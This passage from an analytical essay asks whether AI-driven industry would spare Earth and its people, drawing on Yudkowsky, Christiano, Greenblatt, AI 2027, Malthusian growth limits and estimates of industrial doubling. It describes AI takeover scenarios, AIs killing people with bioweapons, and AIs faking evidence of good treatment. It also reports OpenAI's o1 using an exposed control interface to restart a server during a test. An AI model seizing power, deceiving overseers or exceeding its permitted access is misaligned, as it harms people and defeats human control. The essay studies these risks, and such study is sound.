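Hanson's objection is weak against a preserve that closes only Earth, since the larger economy he wants could still grow in the rest of the solar system. The objection is stronger if people on Earth don't trust those living elsewhere to leave the planet alone. They might then demand inspections, limits on weapons and controls on what AIs may want, which would all restrict life far beyond Earth.

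## The case that Earth will be used first

A law that kept AI industry off Earth would have to hold against firms or AIs that wanted the land. People who expect them to want it give two reasons. The first is that a vast supply of sunlight elsewhere doesn't make Earth's share worthless, so an AI with no interest in people would take that share too. This would apply even to AIs that had already filled the rest of the solar system. The second is that the factories, mines and power lines are all on Earth today, which makes Earth the cheapest place for industry to grow at first. This reason matters most before much industry has left.

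### A gap in the Dyson swarm

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in September 2024 that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, wouldn't spare Earth just because they would lose little by doing so. He imagines that they have built a Dyson swarm dense enough to take all the Sun's light. Earth goes dark unless they leave a gap, which would lose them 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but he doesn't, because being able to afford something isn't a reason to buy it. Similarly, the AIs would do slightly better without the gap, so they would leave it only if they wanted something it provided.

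Some readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that people would be asking to keep something they already have. One reader suggested a closer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a business that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. The founder then asks him for $77 a year so that she won't starve. Most people would pay her. But Yudkowsky had already accepted that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked. His choice depends on whether he wants to help her, and depends little on the size of his fortune. The Arnault comparison therefore doesn't settle whether AIs will care about people. It shows only that the solar system's vast resources wouldn't lead AIs to spare Earth if they didn't care.

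The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting more sunlight however much it already has. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call that a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that keep working at hard problems, and he offers an example from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. In one hacking exercise, the server the model had to break into failed to start. The model found a control interface the testers had left exposed, started a new copy of the server, and made the copy print the secret text it was looking for.

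This is evidence of persistence at a set task, not of unlimited demand for energy. A persistent AI might use only as much energy as its task required. Still, one AI or company with open-ended aims would be enough to create unlimited demand unless the others stopped it, and many companies already have such aims.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might hope to pay for their sunlight by trading with the AIs. The classic reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which Ricardo explained in the same book as his theory of rent. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

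In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Sylvania instead makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and trades 15 of the hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each country has the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain from trading one hot dog for two buns because a hot dog takes as much labour as 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only 1.5 buns in Sylvania.

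The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If Freedonia could save three hours by farming Sylvania's fields itself, it would do better to take them than to trade, unless the losses from conquest outweighed the gains. Yudkowsky points to the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that nobody has to trade with people whom they can force to work or whose resources they can take.

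Even if the law prevents theft, people may not be able to afford to stay where they live. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage implies people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to eat. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that horses did much the same work as engines, but people differ enough from AIs to specialize and trade with them, and people who own AIs may spend their profits on things that other people make. It concedes that this case is plausible and supported by history, but not mathematically guaranteed. The argument also relies heavily on ownership, since a tenant who owns neither AIs nor land will have to outbid a data centre for a place to live.

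### The biosphere as fuel

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, extends the reasoning to forests, crops and animals, which store energy. He argues that an indifferent AI could use this energy as well as the Sun's, and would burn the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took to collect the fuel. Soares said, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day.

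If he is right, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. A solar farm on the same ground would produce more than that within a couple of months and keep running for decades. Fuel is therefore a weak reason to destroy a forest, though an AI in a great hurry might still want the early boost. A stronger reason is to clear land for solar farms.

### Why industry would grow on Earth first

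Even an AI that only wanted to reach space would have good reason to build on Earth first. A new factory on the ground can buy parts from existing factories, draw power from the grid and receive ore by ship. A factory on the Moon has to import most of what it needs by rocket until the Moon has its own suppliers. If machines on Earth can double in number every year, one machine becomes 32 after five years, and all of them can then leave. Launching the first machine immediately would be better only if it could multiply about as fast in space, which it can't do without suppliers. Firms could still launch a few early craft at little cost, but most of the growth would be on the ground.

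Hanson made a similar point about human settlers in a comment that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on Econlib (2008). He wrote that space has no lush gardens like those settlers found in the Americas. He expected people to colonize Antarctica and the oceans long before space, because those are "far less harsh environments with plenty of the sunlight and materials" that space mainly has to offer.

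An article in The Space Review replies that this makes sense only if people go to space for more room. People who just wanted room could start with northern Siberia, the Sahara, the Australian outback or floating cities, all of which are better places to live than Antarctica. This is a fair answer for people who want to explore. But AI industry would mostly need energy, materials and sites, as Hanson assumed, so it could fill several more places on Earth, including those the article lists, before it needed to leave.

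Hanson's argument is weaker for machines in one respect. People can survive more easily in Antarctica than in space, but a solar panel generates much more power in orbit than it would through a polar winter. Companies have put thousands of satellites into orbit while Antarctica has stayed nearly empty, partly because mining is banned there and partly because satellites have a view that nothing on the ground can match. The oceans fit his prediction better. Companies have built oil platforms and wind farms at sea for decades, but they have no mines or factories of that size off Earth. Ships can reach an ocean platform cheaply from existing ports, which would matter as much to an AI firm as it does to an oil company.

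*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines where this could lead. In one of its two endings, called "race", the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robots and factories. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. The zones become overcrowded, so governments create others around the world. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean, and "the only place left to go is the human-controlled areas."

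The AI easily gets permission to expand on Earth because it has already captured governments and the media. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Its robots spread through the solar system only after that. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material to make rings of satellites around the Sun.

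The scenario is presented as one of many possible futures. It doesn't include an estimate of when building a factory in orbit would become cheaper than building another on a prairie, and that timing could change the order of events. People in the story lose their land because nobody is left who can refuse the AI, so crowding alone doesn't explain the outcome. But the scenario shows how space could provide enormous resources too late to help. The off-world industry that would have relieved the pressure on Earth develops within about five years of people's deaths.

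The earlier calculation from Bardi's figures, in which energy use doubles every year and solar panels cover all of Earth's land in a little over eight years, also suggests there might be little warning. Three years before the land ran out, panels would cover only an eighth of it, and Earth wouldn't seem crowded. By the time it ran out, off-world industry would have to be growing very quickly to absorb the demand, even though people might have noticed a shortage of land only recently.

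### The price of sparing people

Yudkowsky's and Soares's conclusions depend on AIs not caring about people at all. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that even a tiny amount of concern could be enough for an AI to spare humanity. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that human societies spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

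This comparison makes a stronger case for mercy than the one with Arnault, because it is based on everything a whole society cares about rather than one man's willingness to help one stranger. At the same rate, Earth's share of sunlight would cost humanity about $45,000 a year, enough to pay for only a few park rangers.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers what would happen if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He estimates how much the AIs would give up by showing humans several kinds of mercy. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

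| What people keep | Cost as a share of the AIs' long-run resources |
|---|---|
| Their minds, copied onto computers | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
| Their bodies, if necessary in shelters | Well under a billionth |
| An Earth without catastrophic environmental damage | More than for bodies alone, but probably still under a billionth |

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people or Earth is delay. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, then pause long enough to move everyone in. A commenter in the wider debate estimated that sparing Earth by growing mainly in space would take less than three extra years, and probably less than one. A patient AI would lose very little from these delays, because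 most of its resources would eventually come from other galaxies, which drift out of reach only over billions of years.

### When a small motive is not enough

Keeping people alive would take few resources, but AIs would do it only if they had some motive to. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have at least a small one, either because they cared a little themselves or because someone else would reward them for it. After allowing for ways a small motive could fail, he puts the chance that it exists and is sufficient at around 70%. A commenter on his notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Nobody has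 a good way to measure how much a future AI will care, so these numbers are mostly guesses by people with different information.

An AI might also care about people too little to save them, as another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. If it would pay only a dollar to save someone's life, it won't save them when it is dismantling Earth and a new habitat costs more than that. Or the AI might care about something that only resembles people. Soares thought this moderately likely, and he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes something similar, with bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like settings all day and approve of whatever the AI does.

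Competition is a more serious problem, because a single AI in a race with others could lose much more by waiting than the billionth estimated for AIs as a group. If industry doubles once a year, an AI that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that doesn't. If industry doubles every month, it ends up half the rival's size. Greenblatt lists such races among the reasons why a small motive might fail, along with AIs too impatient to wait even a month. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. These races would probably happen early, while AIs were competing for factories and sites on Earth and none could leave good land idle without falling behind.

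Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, with a 25% chance that nobody survives. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, puts the expected share of deaths at around 89%. He thinks people would fight rather than go quietly into shelters while the oceans boiled, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the rest survive. An AI could ignore human resistance if it were powerful enough to have nothing to fear from people, but an AI still racing its rivals might not be that powerful.

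### Sparing people as insurance

AIs might also spare people out of caution. An AI that had taken over Earth couldn't rule out later meeting someone stronger, such as an alien civilization or, if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it. That stronger party might not trust an AI that had destroyed its own makers. Since killing everyone can't be undone and keeping people alive would use almost none of its resources, the AI might think the precaution worthwhile.

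It is hard to say how much this insurance would be worth to an AI. The stronger party might not exist, might not care about people, or might be unable to check how the AI had treated them. An AI could also fake evidence of good treatment, or kill everyone and keep records good enough to recreate them if a stronger party ever wanted them back. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots scan their victims' brains and store the copies for "future study or revival". The insurance argument gives an AI some reason to preserve people in one form or another, but little reason to leave them an area as large as a continent.

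### Survival is cheaper than land

Yudkowsky himself notes how little energy people need to stay alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. On sites as good as Bardi's best, the same solar panels would need about 20,000 square kilometres to supply this, roughly the area of Wales. Turning the electricity into food would waste much of it, so the real area would be several times larger. But even supplying all the energy people use today would take only about 475,000 square kilometres of panels, a third of one per cent of Earth's land.

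Today's farms take up far more space than that, but an AI that wanted the farmland could feed people in other ways. It could keep everyone alive, comfortable and well supplied with power while taking more than 99% of the land they now hold. Christiano's and Greenblatt's replies therefore give some hope that people would survive, but much less that they would keep their property. An AI would need a somewhat stronger motive to preserve Earth's environment than to keep people alive, and a still stronger one to leave every landowner's holdings untouched.

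Landowners have better prospects if governments remain able to enforce property rights. An AI firm would then have to buy or rent what it wanted, and it would start making offers early, while nearly all its suppliers were still on Earth.

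## The case that expansion only postpones scarcity

If governments enforce property rights, off-world industry might eventually offer AI firms cheaper sites than they could buy from people, and the pressure on land would ease. Several writers argue that this relief would be temporary. Malthus noted that life would fill millions of worlds if nothing held it back. In the modern version of his argument, nobody can reach new worlds fast enough to keep up with a population that keeps doubling.

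### Why a frontier can't keep up

Suppose colonists leave Earth in all directions at the speed of light, the fastest anything can travel. After t years they have reached everything within t light-years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³ and grows by a fraction 3/t each year. If stars were evenly spaced, the energy and matter within reach could grow by at most 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a millennium and 0.03% after ten thousand years. A population that grows by a constant percentage each year, however small, must eventually outgrow those resources.

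The same thing happens at lower speeds because every settler takes up room, as Vallstrom (2024) points out in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. If settlers spread along a line, on average only one of each settler's offspring will find a new place, however many it has. In space, too, the only unclaimed room is at the edge. After a thousand years of expansion at light speed, only about 0.3% of the settled volume would lie within a light-year of unclaimed territory. Earth would be at the centre, so a firm there that wanted an unclaimed star would have to send its machines a thousand light-years.

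The Sun's total output, rather than distance, limits growth inside the solar system, where sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth. That output is 2.2 billion times the light that strikes Earth, or about 2³¹ times, so an industry that already used all of Earth's sunlight could double 31 times before it needed all of the Sun's. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double every year. At that rate, the 31 doublings would take 31 years.

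The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, enough for another 36 or so doublings, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. If the population doubled every year, those doublings would take about 36 years, and in that time ships travelling at light speed could reach only a few hundred stars. Those stars would allow eight or nine doublings if they were all as bright as the Sun, but most are much dimmer. The population would outpace expansion at light speed after little more than four years, about when the first ships reached the nearest star.

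In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy considers a slower case, in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. This is close to the actual rate over the past hundred years. He intends the example to show how absurd the extrapolation is, not as a forecast.

| Energy used | Doublings from present use | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 13 | about 400 |
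| The Sun's whole output | 44 | about 1,300 |
| The output of every star in the galaxy | 81 | about 2,400 |

At one doubling a year, the middle column also gives the number of years. How long the relief lasts therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the frontier. Hanson (2008) estimates in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that farming populations doubled about once every thousand years. At that pace, energy use would take 44,000 years to reach the Sun's output. Access to a second Sun would then allow another thousand years of growth at the farming rate, compared with one year for an industry that doubled annually.

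### Exporting the surplus

In the 1950s, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin complained that anyone who spoke in public about overpopulation was eventually asked why the surplus couldn't go to other planets. In *Interstellar Migration and the Population Problem*, Hardin (1959) worked out the cost. He guessed that a starship would cost at least $50 a pound. The nuclear submarine *Seawolf* weighed 3,000 tons and carried 100 men, so he allowed 60,000 pounds of ship, or $3 million, for each emigrant. The population of the United States was growing by 3 million a year. Sending that many people away would have cost $9 trillion a year, twenty times the national income.

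Even on very optimistic assumptions, the trip to the nearest star would take 350 years. If the whole world exported its population growth, the fleet would hold about six times as many people as Earth by the time the first ship arrived. Everyone aboard would live in sealed ships under strict birth control, even though the point of leaving was to avoid such limits.

AIs would be far cheaper to send than people. They need no living quarters, and once someone had built computers at another star, AIs could travel there as data by radio. But transmitting software only copies it. The original keeps using power on Earth unless its owner turns it off, so emigration alone wouldn't reduce Earth's AI population.

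Hardin had another objection that doesn't depend on cost. The passengers would have to keep births equal to deaths for ten generations. Only people willing to limit their families could live on the ship, so it would take those who had no need to leave Earth, and the rest would stay behind and fill the planet again. Similarly, firms that moved their AIs into space to spare Earth would leave its best sites to firms that didn't care about sparing it.

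In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1975) ignored cost and assumed a "perfect technology" that could carry emigrants at almost the speed of light. He credited Frank Drake with pointing out that light speed would still limit them. A population growing by 2% a year reaches this limit when its territory has a radius of 150 light-years, because the volume of a sphere expanding at light speed is then also growing by only 2% a year. Von Hoerner estimated that this sphere contains about 30,000 habitable planets, and that settlers would fill them all in only 500 years. A shell around the Sun would provide enough living space for 1,000 years of such growth. However, energy use in the West was growing by 7% a year, and at that rate the Sun's output would meet demand for only 450 years. He concluded that every civilization must solve its population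 problem at home.

O'Neill was more optimistic about space, but his figures lead to a similar result. His study, which the National Space Society has put online, estimated that space could hold at least 20,000 times the population of his day. That is just over 14 doublings, which would take about 500 years at 2% annual growth but only about 14 years for an AI population that doubled every year.

Von Hoerner was badly wrong about population growth. He relied on a formula from *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. The formula fitted the previous two thousand years well, but it predicted that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and in 2025 the population was only a little over eight billion. This failure is a good reason to doubt that human numbers will keep growing,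 but it doesn't affect the geometry, and anything that does grow by 2% a year will still run into the limit at 150 light-years.

### Value without more matter

An economy can also grow by making better use of what it has, so a limit on territory doesn't necessarily limit income. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that such improvement must run out too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes his calculation. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Since there are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light-years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

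Hanson concluded that within a million years the economy must grow more slowly than the population could. A human population can easily grow 1% a year, and a software population even more easily, but an economy that has run out of discoveries and nearby stars can't sustain that rate. From then on, average income can stay above subsistence only if the population grows more slowly than it could. With AI, incomes could start to fall much earlier, because the number of copies can grow faster than even a fast-growing economy.

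The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "economics is about value, not matter." On this view, a shortage of atoms need not keep people poor if they enjoy virtual worlds as much as real ones. In *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and one superb virtual reality machine, in which whatever that person wishes for happens. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

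Caplan's example works partly because it has only one inhabitant. If more people could be made, each would need their own machines and power. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that value, even in a very broad sense, is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

Murphy also argues from prices. He supposes that physical resources stop growing when they make up half the economy, and that everything else grows enough for the whole economy to keep expanding tenfold each century. After 200 years, resources would account for only 0.5% of it. Food and energy would be almost free, so one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy thinks their price would stop falling long before then, and that growth in the rest of the economy would stop too. His argument seems even stronger for AIs, which can't work without power and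 can multiply until they need all of it. However much value AIs create, the owners of energy and sites could charge for access.

### How far efficiency can go

Better technology might postpone scarcity for longer than expanding into the rest of the solar system would. The physicist Seth Lloyd, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, calculated that a one-kilogram computer limited only by physics would outperform an ordinary laptop by about forty orders of magnitude. That is about 133 doublings, compared with the 31 available from the sunlight that misses Earth. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilization could sustain such growth for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

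These are theoretical ceilings, and engineers will probably stop far short of them. Some other technologies have much less room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and that LEDs are within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. Owners don't have to coordinate to get these efficiency gains, since each one profits from using less power. But each owner can use the savings to run more copies, and then total demand for power doesn't fall.

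A more exotic way to save energy is to wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic explain that computing takes less energy in colder surroundings, and that the universe is cooling. A civilization that stored its energy until the distant future might get 10³⁰ times as much computation from it, or about 100 more doublings. But a neighbour that spent its own energy on growth right away might become strong enough to take the store. Waiting therefore requires an agreement among everyone within reach, or very good defences.

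### Why one lineage is enough

The most natural reply is that populations may choose to stop growing. People have largely done so without any global agreement. According to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, more power will probably be available per person when the human population peaks than today.

Hanson doubts that birth rates will stay low, because people who want large families despite modern conditions will leave more descendants. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) replies that culture may change faster than genes and keep birth rates down, but acknowledges that computerized minds might reproduce very quickly and evolve as fast as culture does.

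Vallstrom suggests that AIs might lose interest in growth. In rich countries, extra resources add little to well-being, and he thinks advanced AIs might similarly see no point in colonizing a galaxy. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone doing so, although the absence of other civilizations would explain it equally well. It is also doubtful that the comparison applies to firms, which can profit from running more copies of an AI even if everyone is already content.

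Restraint in AI population growth would prevent scarcity only if it were nearly universal. Suppose a million equally large lineages, each consisting of an AI and its copies, share the solar system. All but one stop growing, and the other doubles every year. After 20 years it is as numerous as all the rest combined. It can restore Malthusian pressure legally, by working for little more than the cost of its hardware and outbidding others for any power or land that comes up for sale. Competition would favour such lineages even more at the frontier of expansion into space.

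Lineages that stop growing don't necessarily become poor. A reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009) granted that families who limit their births will become a small fraction of the population, but pointed out that their numbers need not fall. Landowners who can keep their land would gain from the newcomers' demand. To avoid poverty, tenants who live on wages would need either a share in someone's property or a limit on copying that applied to every lineage. Hardin came to think that people needed limits too, and *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) says in its summary that the population problem "has no technical solution".

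Scarcity would return to Earth even though most of the new crowding would be elsewhere. By Ricardo's reasoning, the rent on a site depends on the best unclaimed alternative. Once owners have claimed the whole solar system, that alternative is at another star, so rents can rise on every site in the solar system, including those on Earth.

### What a delay could buy

Postponing scarcity is still worthwhile if people use the time to settle who owns what and who may copy themselves, and it may be their only chance to do so. Hanson argues in his 2008 essay that while the economy near Earth is growing quickly, people there can send richer and more advanced forces after colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and colonists with many different aims are far away, nobody near Earth can control them. Limits on copying would therefore need a strong and stable government in place before the first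 ships left for the stars.

An industry that already used all of Earth's sunlight would need at least about 31 years to fill the solar system if it doubled every year. If it instead doubled every fifteen years, as today's world economy does, it would take 465 years. Although hardly anyone wanted Antarctica's ore, governments took 32 years to get from the Antarctic Treaty to a ban on mining there.

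## How soon industry could move off Earth

The 31 years that industry would take to fill the solar system begin only after it has used up Earth's sunlight. By then, people would already have felt most of the pressure on their land. Off-world industry could spare them that only if it grew big enough before Earth filled up. Whether it could depends on how fast an automated economy can double on Earth, and how fast one can double in space while making nearly all of its own machines.

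### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder bases his estimate of about one doubling a year on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

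Today extra factories would stand empty because nobody could staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make the workers, their owners could put nearly all output into more factories. How fast the economy could then grow depends on its mix of industries, since new steel mills are useless without more ore and power. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest. Binder applies his method in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the start of a longer series, by solving an equation of this form:

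x = Ux + Rx + gKx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, U gives the materials and services an industry uses up, R gives the worn-out equipment it has to replace, and K gives the buildings and equipment it has to own. The growth rate g is the highest rate at which all the industries can expand together if nobody consumes anything.

In Binder's model, robots and computers built by other industries do all the work. He assumes that AI can do any job a person can, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person on $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't slow growth much. After allowing for poorer ores and construction time, he gets a doubling time of between nine and about 14 months, depending on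 how many hours a week the factories run.

Actual growth would probably be slower. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build more quickly. Binder expects electricity supply to take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

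Some readers of the series suspected that advanced chip factories would hold everything else back because they take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up too small a part of the necessary capital for that. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and someone who reposted the interview commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, since von Neumann's method gives a maximum growth rate, and owners or governments could settle for much less. But competition would push them toward the maximum. If two countries start with equal production and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years.

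### Growth that speeds up

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) get a similar starting figure from simpler calculations. American manufacturers own buildings and machines worth about twice the value they add each year, so in principle they could reproduce those assets in two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. In the second calculation, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 of work a year would earn back its cost in five months, though the cost of building new factories would lengthen this. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him with helping to suggest the first method.

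Binder keeps technology fixed in that calculation. Davidson and Hadshar let it improve, since products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three six months each, and so on, ten doublings would take less than five and a half years. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could double. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days.

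In their appendix, they consider whether Earth would fill up before growth got that fast. They assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that strikes Earth, and that each robot would run on 100 watts, like a human body. That is enough for 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. By the time there were that many, experience would have cut the doubling time from a year to a few days on their cautious assumptions, and to a few hours on their middle ones. They add that the mines and factories needed to make the robots might improve more slowly.

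A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, but most of them would put little pressure on Earth. For the first 21, the robots would use less power than people use now, and the last nine would take them from there to the limit.

Binder does consider better technology in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, where he designs a solar power system for fast growth. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last only a year. He estimates that they could double the energy supply in ten days to a month. The films would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all of Earth's land. Reaching that level from today's energy use would take just over eight doublings, so even at a month each, the land would run out in less than nine months. But this estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, which need longer supply chains, could easily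 take longer to double. The design also relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers haven't yet produced at scale.

The number of doublings possible on Earth depends on which resource runs out. Davidson and Hadshar think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. Chip production starts from a much smaller base, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that it could grow about 100,000-fold on Earth's energy, or nearly 17 doublings. Waste heat could set a lower limit than any of these. Ten doublings is a reasonable round number for energy use, and an economy that doubled every year would complete them in a decade.

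### A plan for taking Mercury apart

Estimates for off-world industry rest on much less data, since nobody has built a factory in space that can make its own parts. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how fast machines could build a Dyson swarm with such factories. They wanted to show that a civilization could easily send probes to other galaxies, and their title refers to how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for those probes.

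The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to dig up rock, launch it into space electromagnetically and turn it into solar collectors, which beam power back to lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of this power goes into launching, and half the rock is usable. They allow five years from digging up rock to having a working collector in orbit. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of it in the last four years.

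Growth would be fast despite the five-year cycle, because by these figures a square kilometre of panels can lift enough rock in that time to make several hundred more. The finished swarm would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first panels, which is 55 doublings in 31 years. The area would double about every seven months, faster than Binder's economy doubles on Earth.

However, this comparison makes Mercury look better than it should. Binder counts every mill and machine tool that has to multiply along with the power supply, while Armstrong and Sandberg count energy, rock and time, and don't separately work out how fast the mines, refineries and launchers could reproduce. They argue that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, because exponential growth will finish the job in a few cycles. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how long it would take to get the loop working.

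Earlier designs for self-copying machines suggest that moving industry off Earth might take a while. NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, and that year the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying probe whose replicator weighed 500 tons and took 500 years to reproduce, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram replicator for their own probes, and they point out that a one-gram acorn can build an oak. The two replicators differ in weight by a factor of more than ten million, which suggests how little anyone knows about the machinery.

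In a talk on the scheme, Armstrong guessed that people could have the first panels on Mercury in about 15 years "if the entire world felt like it". An Earth economy that doubled every year would reach the planet's limits sooner. AI engineers would presumably work faster, but they would also speed up building on Earth.

In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman found that heat would limit the later stages of taking the planet apart. If all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 kelvin. The launchers would start to melt about two decades in, and the rest of the job could take from decades to millennia. The blogger suggests switching at that point to asteroids, which can shed heat more easily because they are spread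 out.

This is a serious obstacle to capturing all of the Sun's light, but a minor one for relieving Earth. By the same physics, Mercury's surface could radiate about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts at 1,000 kelvin, about 24 times the sunlight that strikes Earth. The machines could therefore build an industry much larger than any on Earth before they had to slow down.

### Energy, distance and spare parts

Murphy doubts that anyone will get much use out of space. In *Stranded Resources*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, he accepts that asteroids hold a great deal of metal. A single iron-nickel asteroid a kilometre across would increase the known nickel resource more than tenfold. But he objects to the cost of moving the metal.

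A rocket has to carry fuel to push the rest of its fuel, so its needs rise steeply with the change in speed:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Murphy imagines an asteroid in a convenient orbit, which needs a change in velocity of only 5 kilometres per second to reach Earth. With chemical rockets, that takes about twice the asteroid's mass in fuel. A change of 20 kilometres per second, roughly what a trip from the ground to the asteroid belt requires, would take about 84 times the final mass in fuel. A solar sail needs no fuel, but one the size of Egypt would take 350 years to change the asteroid's velocity by 5 kilometres per second. Murphy also considers a tanker that fills up with methane on Saturn's moon Titan. It would burn so much on the way that it would reach the inner solar system about 0.1% full.

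These calculations are a good argument against shipping raw materials to Earth in bulk. An AI industry in space would have little reason to do so, since it could use metal where it found it and send only data to Earth. If it did need to move rock, it could throw it off an airless world without using rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that throwing a kilogram off Mercury would take about nine megajoules, which a square metre of their panels would collect in about 50 minutes.

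Murphy's more recent objections, in Do the Math's *2025* (2025), are mostly about people. The International Space Station costs over a million dollars per occupant per day, recycles less than half of its oxygen and needs a delivery from Earth about every 45 days. Machines don't need oxygen, but they need repairs, and a factory that depended on deliveries of spare parts would have a similar problem.

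A lunar factory wouldn't have to make everything itself. If it could produce 99% of its own mass, it would need to import one tonne for every hundred it built. Chips are a natural import because they are light and very hard to make. The factory's growth would then depend on how many chips it could get from Earth, where AI firms would want them too.

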